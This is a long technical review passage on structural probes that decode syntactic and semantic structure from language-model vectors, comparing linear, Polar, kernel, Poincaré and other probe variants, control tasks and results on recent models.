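A model might use distance and direction for structures besides grammar. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, using short texts that describe entities and the relations between them. The texts covered five domains: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help one another, family trees and metro maps. A typical description begins "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt."

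The order of the statements was random, as was the choice between equivalent wordings such as "left of" and "right of". Related entities still tend to appear close together, so Diego-Simón and colleagues ended each text with a list of all the entities in a fixed order and took the vectors from that list. This way, closeness in the text couldn't be mistaken for closeness in the structure.

The revised probe differs from the earlier one in two ways. The distance loss now depends on whether distances are ranked correctly, not on whether their values match. Training learns the prototypes together with the matrix, instead of computing them afterwards as averages. For each related pair, the angular loss compares the pair's cosine with each prototype against a target, which is 1 for the correct relation, −1 for its reverse and 0 for all others. The weight λ is 5, and the default rank is 512.

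In the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, the probe's distances on new structures had a rank correlation of about .80 with the true distances. For relation types, the correlation was about .50 to .70. Both correlations were close to zero on a randomly initialized copy of the model. Scores rose with model size and training length, and a probe of rank about 32 was enough for most of the performance.

The scores fell as the structures grew. For people's interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the score for relation types by more than half. New wordings for the relations, such as "rightward of", lowered the scores modestly, but new entity names lowered them much more. The probe still did better than chance on new names, though the drop suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the original 13 names.

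Diego-Simón and colleagues also point out that a polar code in flat space can't represent relations that hold between one entity and several others. For example, three sisters are all siblings of one another, but no single direction can lead from each of them to both of the others, so the researchers gave "sibling" no prototype. The limit also applies to syntax, where the two adjectives of "dog" pose a related problem because they share both a head and a relation.

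They note a second problem in family trees, where the order of relations matters. A mother's father and a father's mother are different people, but adding the same two steps in either order leads to the same point. This is an advantage on a grid, where moving right and then up leads to the same place as moving up and then right. A dependency tree is more like a family tree, because each path from the root leads to a different word.

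The 2026 study also tested whether the model uses the code. It gave Llama 500 structures with a question about each, such as which variable is immediately greater than y. Larger errors in the probed relation types correlated with lower scores for the right answer. Errors in the probed distances did not, so the test provides evidence only that Llama uses the angular half of the code.

In a further experiment, the researchers mapped the prototypes back into the model's space and added them to the vector of the correct answer. In the middle layers, adding a prototype raised the probability of that answer, and subtracting it lowered the probability. A polar code predicts this result, but the researchers compared only the two signs. Many arbitrary directions would also have opposite effects when added and subtracted, so a random vector of the same length would have been a useful control. The 2024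 study did not test its prototypes for subjects, objects and other grammatical relations in this way.

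## Why probes are kept linear, and how the variants compare in capacity

The Polar Probe gets labels and directions from a single matrix, while the kernel and Poincaré probes add a nonlinear function meant to recover more edges. Researchers disagree about whether such additions make a probe better. Some want a probe to be as weak as possible, so that its success must come from the language model's vectors. Others reply that a weak probe underestimates what the vectors contain. When comparing variants, a higher score is an advantage only if the extra accuracy comes from the vectors and not from the probe itself.

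### The case for a weak probe

BERT's vectors preserve nearly everything about a sentence, so a large network that took them as input could learn to parse from the treebank. Its accuracy would be weak evidence that the vectors already encoded the tree. A single matrix can't learn to parse this way, because it transforms each word's vector separately and can't use "chased" to decide where "dog" belongs. If the two words still come out one step apart, either that distance was likely from the words alone or BERT had already added information about the sentence to their vectors.

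Linear probes also make sense if the aim is to find information the model can use. The next layer of BERT starts by multiplying the vectors by matrices, so it can immediately use anything a matrix can extract. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, quote an early version of this argument by Alain and Bengio, who wrote that a deep network has to produce a final layer that a linear classifier can easily use.

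Saphra and Lopez objected in 2019 that models are rarely trained to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect that it will be. Each layer of BERT also contains a nonlinear network, which could use information encoded nonlinearly. White and colleagues write that the restriction to linear maps "seems arbitrary".

For syntax, we think linearity matters less than whether a probe can combine information from across the sentence. Chen and colleagues' recurrent network, which they put in front of their probes, could do this, and it turned the probes into parsers. The kernel and Poincaré functions are more flexible than a matrix alone, but they take at most two words as input, which makes them far weaker than a parser.

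### A stronger probe as a tighter estimate

The most radical case against weak probes comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property, or how uncertain its value is before we look at the vectors. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't compute H(T | R) directly, but it is never larger than a probe's cross-entropy, which is the probe's average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vectors carry about the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

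For English dependency labels, the entropy H(T) is 4.48 bits. The best of 50 neural networks trained on multilingual BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.45 bits, so the vectors contain at least 4.03 bits of information about the label. If a weaker probe had a cross-entropy of 1.45 bits, the estimate would drop to 3.03 bits, even though the vectors were the same. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the structure.

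Under the same framework, if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does, because the original sentence can in principle be reconstructed from them. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. They recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, but do not define ease.

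This is a large concession to the case for weak probes, since linearity is one crude definition of ease of extraction. Their results also depend on that ease. For part-of-speech tagging, they estimated that BERT's vectors held less information than those of fastText, a set of word vectors without context, in six of eleven languages. BERT's vectors can't actually hold less, because they also identify the word. The estimates were lower because the information was harder to extract from BERT's vectors with limited data.

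The argument also doesn't apply directly to structural probes, because they output distances rather than probabilities. A higher UUAS therefore doesn't imply a tighter bound on mutual information. DepProbe's label matrix does output probabilities, so its cross-entropy could give such a bound for labels.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. In its control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, a probe can learn this only by memorizing it.

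Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on a control task, on the first contextual layer of ELMo. Their simplest probe for finding each word's head was bilinear, meaning it scores two words by a weighted sum of products of their coordinates.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
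| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Head, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(Dropout sets random inputs to zero during training. The paper's text gives the plain bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its table assigns that figure to the version with dropout.)

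For parts of speech, the hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point but greatly increases the probe's capacity to memorize. This is the best evidence for keeping probes linear. The results for predicting heads are more mixed. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers reached 92.8 percent accuracy, compared with 91.0 percent for the bilinear probe. They conclude that a bilinear function can't extract everything that ELMo encodes about trees.

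Pimentel and colleagues question why a good probe should be bad at memorizing, given that learning a language involves memorizing words. They also point out that a lookup table with no trained parameters would solve the control task almost perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem when it replaced the usual classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method reached 74.5 percent on a part-of-speech control, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

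The contradiction arises because control answers depend only on the word, and the vectors identify the word, so high control accuracy can come partly from the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That inference seems too strong.

### Why word-level controls don't carry over to trees

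Hewitt and Liang's control for heads gives each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to yourself, to the first word or to the last word. Suppose "the" and "a" attach to the first word, "dog" attaches to the last, and "chased" and "cat" attach to themselves. In "The dog chased a cat", "a" depends on "The", "dog" depends on "cat", and the other three words are their own heads, so the sentence splits into three pieces.

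This is no problem for a probe that chooses each head independently, but a distance probe needs a distance for every pair of words, and no path connects "dog" to "chased". Fixing a random distance for each pair of vocabulary words doesn't work either. If "dog" and "cat" are each one step from "chased", they can't be four steps from each other in any tree. For these reasons, White and colleagues used no control task.

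A control task for trees has to assign answers to whole sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček draw a random tree for each sentence, and Pimentel and colleagues, in *Pareto Probing*, shuffle the heads within each sentence, which usually doesn't produce a tree. Nothing a probe learns from one such sentence helps with the next, so both teams measure memorization on the training data. Hewitt and Liang could test their control on new sentences because it assigns answers to words, and the same words recur. The resulting selectivity figures measure different things, so they aren't comparable.

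A random tree also removes regularities that a probe could use without information about the sentence, such as the high share of arcs between neighboring words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in another area. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Because early states work more often than late ones, one of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main experiments beat this control, so they detect more than position.

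For syntax, a comparable control would swap the correct trees among sentences of the same length. A probe could still learn typical tree shapes from the swapped trees and apply them to new sentences. The gap between its accuracy on real trees and on swapped ones would then measure what it had extracted about each particular sentence.

### Weighing accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues train many probes of different complexity on the same vectors, rather than choosing between strong and weak probes. They keep the probes that no other probe beats in both accuracy and simplicity, and these form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under the curve, the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how well a representation does over the whole range of complexity.

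Their experiments show why simplicity alone is a bad criterion for choosing a probe. With very simple probes, the best vectors for part-of-speech tagging are one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. Looking up each word's label in the training data gets 86 percent of English parts of speech and 68 percent of dependency labels right.

Full parsing is harder to solve by lookup, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend it as a probing task. This supports using probes that try to recover whole trees. On English, BERT's hypervolume for parsing is 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scores higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scores 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

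For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The singular values of B are the absolute values of the orthogonal probe's scales, so Limisiewicz and Mareček's sparsity penalty penalizes the nuclear norm of B. Their results with increasing penalties already trace a curve of this kind.

Pimentel and colleagues compare probes of different types by the accuracy each reaches on its training data after the labels are shuffled. They suggest that such comparisons could test a probe's geometric assumptions. The measure would suit the Poincaré probe well, because neither its rank nor its parameter count reflects the effect of curvature.

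Voita and Titov proposed another measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020): the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. This number falls as the probe becomes more accurate, but rises with the effort needed to achieve that accuracy. Computing description length requires probabilities, so a distance probe would first need a way to turn its distances into probabilities of trees.

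### The variants side by side

Each parameter count below is for one model and rank. The counts for DirProbe and DepProbe, and the controls for both, come from the same experiment by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues. The counts for the linear, Poincaré and Polar probes follow from the sizes of their matrices.

| Probe | Map | Distance | Loss | Decoder | Output | Trained parameters | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
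| Linear | matrix B | squared Euclidean | absolute error | minimum spanning tree | edges | 65,536 (BERT-large, rank 64) | vectors without learned context |
| Orthogonal, eight tasks | shared rotation, scales for each task | squared Euclidean | absolute error, orthogonality penalty | spanning tree, or heads chosen with predicted depths | edges, directions | 1,056,768 (BERT-large) | random trees |
| RBF kernel | matrix B | RBF distance | absolute error, penalties on BᵀB | minimum spanning tree | edges | same as linear | none |
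| Poincaré | two matrices, exponential map | squared hyperbolic | absolute error | minimum spanning tree | edges | 53,248 (BERT-base, rank 64) | vectors without context |
| DirProbe | two matrices | Euclidean, plus depth | absolute error | nearest shallower word | edges, directions | 197,000 (multilingual BERT, rank 128) | none |
| DepProbe | two matrices | plain Euclidean | absolute error, cross-entropy | spanning tree grown from the predicted root | edges, directions, labels | 127,000 (multilingual BERT, rank 128) | none |
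| Polar | matrix B | squared Euclidean, plus angle | absolute error, angular loss | spanning tree, then closest prototype | edges, directions, labels | 131,072 (BERT-large, rank 128) | randomly initialized model |

### Why parameter counts mislead

White and colleagues defend the kernel probe by pointing out that it has the same number of parameters as the linear one. They add that this keeps complexity equal only if the number of parameters is a good proxy for complexity, which it usually isn't.

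Some parameters have no effect on what a probe can express. For example, the Poincaré probe's second matrix is redundant but accounts for 4,096 of its 53,248 parameters. DepProbe produces a more complete tree than DirProbe with 36 percent fewer parameters.

On BERT-large, the orthogonal probe has about half as many degrees of freedom as parameters. Its rotation has 1,024² entries and its eight scaling vectors have 1,024 each, for a total of 1,056,768 parameters. But the columns of a rotation must be perpendicular and have length 1, so only 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 of its entries can vary freely. Limisiewicz and Mareček report 523,766 degrees of freedom for the whole probe. Their formula includes the scaling vectors and gives 531,968, so the printed figure is probably the count for the rotation alone, with one digit wrong.

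They conclude that their probe has more parameters than the linear probe but fewer degrees of freedom. This is true only if every entry of B counts as free. Applying a rotation after B doesn't change any distances, so they depend only on the symmetric matrix A = BᵀB, which has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 free entries at full rank. An orthogonal probe with one task has the same number, since the two probes are equivalent. The joint probe has slightly more, but it handles eight tasks, for which separate linear probes would need about 4.2 million.

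Probes with the same number of parameters can also differ in what they can represent. With the same B, the RBF kernel gives the same tree as the linear probe, while the polynomial kernel can give a different one. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013), a thesis on learned distance functions, warns that adding a kernel can encourage overfitting, because constraints on individual pairs are much easier to satisfy in a nonlinear space.

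Finally, a parameter count does not account for how training selects a probe. *Pareto Probing* distinguishes a probe's capacity, the functions it could represent, from its bias, the functions that training tends to find. Bias explains both the single-task orthogonal probe's weaker memorization of random trees and the RBF kernel's gain in UUAS.

### Why the published scores don't form a ranking

Four studies compared a variant with a linear probe on English:

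| Study | Vectors | Treebank | UUAS, linear | UUAS, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | multilingual BERT, last layer | Universal Dependencies | 58.0 | 62.8 (RBF kernel) |
| Pal and Pawar | BERT, last layer | English Web Treebank | 66.7 | 69.7 (RBF on each word) |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT-base, layer 7 | Penn Treebank | 79.8 | 83.7 (Poincaré) |
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | BERT-large, layer 15 | English Web Treebank | 82.3 | 82.5 (orthogonal) |

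The linear probe's score varies by 24 points, about five times the largest gain from any variant. On the same vectors, the orthogonal probe and the RBF kernel can both produce exactly the trees that a linear probe can, so the orthogonal probe's lead of almost 20 points in the last column must come from differences in models, layers, data and training.

Other differences are less visible. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' scores include punctuation. A final period is easy to label but usually depends on the main verb, which may be many words away, so including it can raise label accuracy while making attachment harder to predict. The ranks range from 64 for the Poincaré probe to 1,024 for the orthogonal one. The meaning of "linear probe" also varies, since White and colleagues write their baseline with the plain distance, while Hewitt and Manning squared it. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure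 Beyond Universal Dependencies* also standardizes the vectors before training, which can change how easily training finds a good matrix.

The metrics also can't be converted into one another, because a wrong root lowers UAS and LAS but not UUAS. The Polar Probe's LAS of 70.2 and DepProbe's 60 therefore can't be compared with the UUAS figures in the table. They also can't be compared directly with each other, because the Polar Probe's score is for English on BERT-large and DepProbe's is an average over 13 languages on multilingual BERT.

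### An experiment that would allow a ranking

A fair comparison would train every variant on the same frozen vectors, from all layers of at least two models, with the same sentences and the same treatment of punctuation. It would train each probe at several ranks and from several random initializations, because many of the reported gains are only a few points.

The perceptron loss alone can improve a linear probe, so separating the effect of the loss from that of the geometry requires training each distance function twice, once with the absolute error and once with the perceptron loss. If the Poincaré probe's lead over the linear probe disappeared when both used the better loss, curvature would not explain that lead. Decoding the RBF kernel's trained matrix with ordinary distances would also confirm that it yields the same trees.

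All the probes should then be scored on UUAS and DSpr. Those that output directions or labels should also be scored on UAS and LAS, with and without the correct root supplied, to separate root errors from attachment errors. Plotting each score against the probe's success on shuffled trees would show whether a gain came with more memorization. An untrained network and the context-free layer 0 would serve as baselines for every probe.

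No published study seems to have done all this, but several cover parts of it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran DirProbe and DepProbe on the same 13 treebanks. In their 2025 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the linear and Polar probes on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2 and Mistral, using the same filtered treebank and the same spanning-tree step. That is the right design for testing whether the angular loss makes the probe recover fewer correct edges.

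*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* provides the broadest comparison across models, with linear, orthogonal and head-word probes trained on many of the same language models. The head-word probe predicts each word's head, so it also captures the direction of each dependency. On BLiMP, a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, models that scored well with the linear probe also tended to score well with the orthogonal probe. Scores from the linear and head-word probes had only a moderate positive correlation.

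*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* infers from a correlation across models that the orthogonal probe's extra dimensions aren't critical for finding the tree. But the correlation shows only that the two probes rank the models similarly. It would be the same if one probe recovered five points more of the tree in every model.

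## What the probes show on recent language models

Since 2025, researchers have run structural probes on dozens of newer language models. The results make it harder to treat a high UUAS as a sign that a model handles grammar well. In a comparison of 32 models, probe accuracy did not explain the models' scores on grammatical tests, and other studies found that probes often miss arcs between distant words. Most of this work uses the linear probe. Fewer experiments have changed a model's vectors to test whether the model uses the structure a probe finds, and those experiments rarely include the variants.

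### Probe accuracy and grammatical tests

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* covers 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one of them, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, generate text from left to right. Seven are encoders similar to BERT, and four are T5 models of different sizes, which combine an encoder with a text generator. If models rely on the trees that probes find in their vectors, the models with more accurate trees should also make fewer grammatical mistakes.

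The grammatical tests come from BLiMP, which has 67 test suites of 1,000 sentence pairs each, covering 13 phenomena. One pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The probes parse only the grammatical sentence.

The study trains linear, orthogonal and head-word probes on parsed newspaper text. Like the linear probe, the head-word probe multiplies the vectors by a matrix and measures Euclidean distance, but it is trained to pick each word's head from the other words and an artificial root. If a shorter distance counts as a better score, every word has to be closer to its head than to any other candidate. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" must be closer to "chased" than to "The", and "chased" must be closer to the artificial root than to either noun. Arcs therefore have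 to get shorter towards the root, which gives them a direction even though distance is symmetric.

A head-word probe is in effect a linear probe with a different loss. If it gets every head right, it would also produce the correct undirected tree with the ordinary decoder, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the edge between a point and its nearest neighbor.

The orthogonal probe's scores follow the linear probe's more closely than the head-word probe's scores do. This is partly because the study trained the orthogonal probe only on the layer where the linear probe did best. The linear and orthogonal probes are also equivalent at full rank, so here they differ mainly in the linear probe's rank of 256 and in their training.

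The study then fits a regression line for each probe, with the probe's score predicting the model's BLiMP accuracy. A slope of 0.1 means that ten more points of probe accuracy go with one more point on BLiMP. The p-values are in brackets, and those for single phenomena include a correction for testing 13 of them:

| Probe | All of BLiMP | Anaphor agreement | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
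| Linear | 0.133 (.117) | 0.165 (.019) | −0.108 (1.0) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 (.157) | 0.173 (.002) | −0.119 (1.0) |
| Head-word | 0.000 (.998) | 0.102 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) |
| Control | 0.127 (.165) | 0.025 (1.0) | −0.343 (.178) |

No syntax probe significantly predicts how well models do on BLiMP as a whole, and the linear probe explains only about 5 percent of the variation between models. The only significant results are for anaphor agreement, which tests whether a word such as "herself" matches the noun it refers to.

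The control probe in the last row predicts how similar two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors without context. It measures the general quality of a model's vectors and should be unrelated to syntax. Yet it significantly predicts BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms, with a slope of 0.287. One significant result among 13 phenomena is therefore weak evidence that a syntax probe has found something the model uses.

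The paper's sample of 32 models is too small to support its conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" grammatical performance. Calculated from the p-value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the linear probe's slope on all of BLiMP is about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, ten more points of UUAS would correspond to three more points on BLiMP, which would be a useful relationship.

A second test checks whether the linear probe finds the one edge that matters in each sentence, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". It uses four difficult suites, two on agreement and two on question words. In three of them, for most models, either the probe or the model was right, but not both, in about 40 to 60 percent of the sentences. This is close to what unrelated outcomes would produce. A probe that finds the edge half of the time will match a model's successes and failures half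 of the time by chance, however accurate the model is.

The choice of tree may weaken the relationship further. When "plays" is the subject of "have alarmed", it agrees with "have", but Universal Dependencies draws the subject arc to "alarmed". A model could therefore encode the link that determines agreement and get a lower UUAS as a result. The single-edge test leaves such sentences out, while the regressions include them.

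The results suggest that the orthogonal probe's extra dimensions don't make its trees more informative about a model's behavior. Adding direction doesn't help either, since the head-word probe has the weakest relationship with BLiMP as a whole. Agreement depends on which noun is the subject, but none of these probes predicts labels. DepProbe and the Polar Probe do, so a more relevant test would be whether they find an edge and also label it "subject". The study also leaves out the kernel and Poincaré probes.

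*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on grammaticality instead of syntax trees. A probe trained on BLiMP was almost perfect on the study's own synthetic sentences. Model vectors can evidently contain extractable information about grammaticality, whether or not a tree probe's score reflects it.

### Distance, depth and interfering nouns

An average UUAS also does not show which sentences a probe gets wrong. Diego-Simón and colleagues examined this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* by scoring each arc separately for the linear and Polar Probes on BERT-large, Llama-2 and Mistral.

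On ordinary web text, both probes were less accurate when more words separated the head from its dependent and when the head was deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, they were about as accurate as distances between the model's vectors computed without a trained matrix. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were in context.

Distance and depth often increase together in real text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary the two more independently. They scored only the arc between subject and verb:

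| Construction | Example | Effect on the subject–verb arc |
|---|---|---|
| Added adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | longer, with no other noun in between |
| Prepositional phrase | The mouse by the cat moves | longer, with another noun in between |
| Center embedding | The mouse that the cat chases moves | inner arcs are deeper but shorter |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the mouse moves | inner arcs are deeper but equally long |

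With adverbs, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe lost accuracy more slowly than the linear probe, so the angular loss seems to help with longer arcs, although it in principle conflicts with the distance loss. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the additional syntactic information makes the Polar Probe less dependent on surface cues.

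Probe accuracy depends more on word distance than on depth. In center-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but stand next to each other, and the probes find their arc more reliably than the outer ones. The raw vectors do equally well on this innermost arc, so it is a poor test of a trained probe. In right-branching sentences, where the distance stays the same, accuracy falls with depth but recovers somewhat towards the end of the sentence.

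The Polar Probe parses sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The mouse by the cat moves", incorrectly more often than correctly. It tends to join the verb to both nouns, and because a spanning tree can't contain a loop, it then has to leave out the edge between "mouse" and "cat". It also makes errors in attaching the preposition. In the probe's original study, the words of a main clause kept nearly the same positions however much text separated them, but stable positions evidently don't guarantee that the decoder picks the right edges.

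The probe makes more mistakes when both nouns have the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differ, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". Diego-Simón and colleagues explain that either noun fits the verb in the first case. They cite earlier studies of verb prediction that found the opposite pattern in language models, which are more confident in the right verb form when the second noun has the same number. If the probe and the model have trouble with different sentences, this could be one reason *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* found so little connection between them.

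BERT-large makes somewhat fewer of these errors than the two generative models. A likely reason is that Llama-2 and Mistral process text from left to right, so a word's vector can't depend on the words after it. The tree distance between "chased" and "cat" is 1 in "The dog chased a cat" but 2 in "The dog chased a cat toy", where "cat" modifies "toy". A left-to-right model has the same vectors for "chased" and "cat" in both sentences, so any probe that computes a distance from two word vectors must give the same distance for both, whether its space is flat or curved. BERT's vectors can differ because it processes the whole sentence.

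The finding on predictability may not extend to invented words. Diego-Simón and colleagues take it as a sign that probes should perform better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep arcs. But the finding concerns unexpected real words, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found that probes performed clearly worse on sentences made with pseudowords.

The 2025 study lists several possible causes for the failures. Most training arcs connect adjacent words, which biases the probe towards short arcs. The model may encode syntax along a curved surface that a matrix distorts, or it may not encode the correct structure at all. Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend trying non-Euclidean probes and training on controlled sentences with more long and deep arcs. We think the controlled sentences should come first, because a curved probe trained on the same short arcs would have the same bias.

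### Scoring one relation at a time

Vigneaux and colleagues asked which grammatical relations a linear probe recovers best. Their study of August 2026 introduces the undirected attachment score by label, or UASL:

UASL(relation) = correct edges with that relation that the probe recovers / all correct edges with that relation

In a faulty prediction for "The dog chased a cat", the decoder joins "a" to "chased" and leaves out the edge between "chased" and "cat". The UASL is 100 percent for subjects and determiners and 0 percent for objects. The average of these scores, weighted by the number of edges for each relation, is the UUAS, which is 75 percent here. The false edge between "a" and "chased" doesn't lower any relation's UASL, because it isn't in the correct tree and so has no label.

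LAS scores the heads and labels that a probe predicts. UASL scores a probe that predicts neither, and uses the treebank's labels only to sort the edges after decoding. If a labeling probe called "dog" an object, it would lose a point of LAS, but the edge between "dog" and "chased" would still count towards the UASL for subjects.

The scores vary widely between relations. The probe does best on fixed expressions such as "as well as" and on passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, such as "burned because I forgot them". It recovers objects better than subjects. Frequency doesn't explain the ranking, since adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries but score far lower.

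Two factors account for most of the variation. One is word distance: 90 percent of object arcs span at most four words, while the corresponding figure is seven for subjects and 17 for adverbial clauses. The other is how varied the heads of a relation are. Vigneaux and colleagues measure this with an entropy that treats similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σ over heads x of p(x) log₂ Σ over heads y of Z(x, y) p(y)

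Here p(x) is the share of the relation's arcs that have x as their head, and Z is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. For a relation with two equally common heads, the entropy is 1 bit if their similarity is 0, 0.42 bits if it is 0.5, and 0 bits if it is 1.

For the 42 relations on BERT-base, the regression gives:

UASL = 1.045 − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance − 0.082 × head entropy

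With natural logarithms, doubling all the distances in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 points, and each additional bit of head entropy lowers it by 8. Among relations with the same mean distance, those with more varied distances score higher, which Vigneaux and colleagues attribute to their larger number of short arcs. The three factors explain 74 percent of the variation on BERT-base and between 61 and 75 percent on DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J.

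The effect of head entropy suggests that the probed structure is less abstract than a grammar, which would treat subjects the same way whatever their verb. Vigneaux and colleagues suspect that it is harder for attention heads to connect a dependent to its syntactic head when the possible syntactic heads point in many different directions, but the regression can't confirm this mechanism. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect, which is relevant to DepProbe because it predicts a relation from the dependent alone.

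A control experiment shows that the pattern doesn't come from the treebank. Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. The best UUAS was 9.3 percent, roughly what random trees would score on sentences of this length. The effect of distance almost disappeared, with a coefficient of −0.002.

These results don't establish whether long arcs are hard for the language model to encode or only for the linear probe to extract. Applying the same analysis to the variants would help distinguish the two. For example, if the Poincaré probe's advantage on long arcs came from its geometry, its scores should decline less with distance than those of a linear probe with an equally low loss.

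### Why recent studies return to the linear probe

The choice of probe in recent work on dependency trees is narrow. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the linear probe to study the order in which BERT builds up a sentence's structure across its layers. It joins the studies already described:

| Study | Models | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* | 32 models, up to 8 billion parameters | linear, orthogonal, head-word |
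| Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) | BERT-large, Llama-2, Mistral | linear, Polar |
| *Derivational Probing* | BERT, with GPT-2 for comparison | linear |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | five models and a shuffled control | linear |
| *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* | 13 models, 1 to 27 billion parameters | linear |

None of the five studies trains a kernel, Poincaré or DepProbe model. Several use the probe to compare layers, relations or sentence types. A simple probe with well-known behavior suits that purpose, even if another would recover a few more edges.

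*Derivational Probing* separates edges into large-scale and small-scale structure. In "The dog chased a cat", the edges from the verb to "dog" and "cat" are large-scale, and the edges from the two determiners to their nouns are small-scale. For each layer, the study trains a matrix on a weighted average of all the layers up to that point. It then calculates an "expected layer", the average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer improves the UUAS. If the UUAS for subject phrases rises from 40 to 70 at layer 1 and to 80 at layer 2, then stays there, the expected layer is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 1.25.

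In BERT, small-scale structure has a lower expected layer than large-scale structure, so the study concludes that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the two develop more or less in parallel. However, arcs within a phrase are usually shorter than arcs to the main verb, so a model that simply connected nearby words first would also appear to work from the bottom up. Vigneaux and colleagues did find that deeper layers are better at long arcs.

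The study also compares this timing with grammatical behavior on 1,000 pairs of agreement sentences with an intervening noun. When the models chose the wrong verb form, the large-scale structure tended to appear too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The study infers that this step has an optimal range of layers. But BERT-base failed on only 16 pairs and BERT-large on 17, which is weak evidence for two opposite patterns.

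### Edits along a probe's directions

All the evidence so far in this section is correlational. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains what interventions add. If removing information about a feature makes a model worse at a task, this is evidence that the model uses that information. If shifting the vectors towards the feature's correct value makes the model better, this suggests that the model had represented the feature wrongly.

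In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy applied this idea to structural probes. They trained nonlinear versions of Hewitt and Manning's probe and used them to change which parse BERT's vectors encoded. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), which develops a new probe for such experiments, the edits changed the output of pretrained BERT but not that of a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* adds that the effects weren't consistent across models or probes. When an edit has no effect, the model might not use the tree, or it might get it from a part of the vector that the edit didn't change.

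Other interventions concern syntax but not tree distance. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, changed how BERT's vectors encode relative clauses, left their other content intact, and measured the effect on agreement. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) approximates a network's vectors as sums of terms, each pairing an item with a role, and then edits those terms. Edits that followed sentence structure had the intended effect with high accuracy, for instance in turning active sentences into passive ones, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. This is good evidence that networks use structure, but it doesn't favor any of the probes' geometries.

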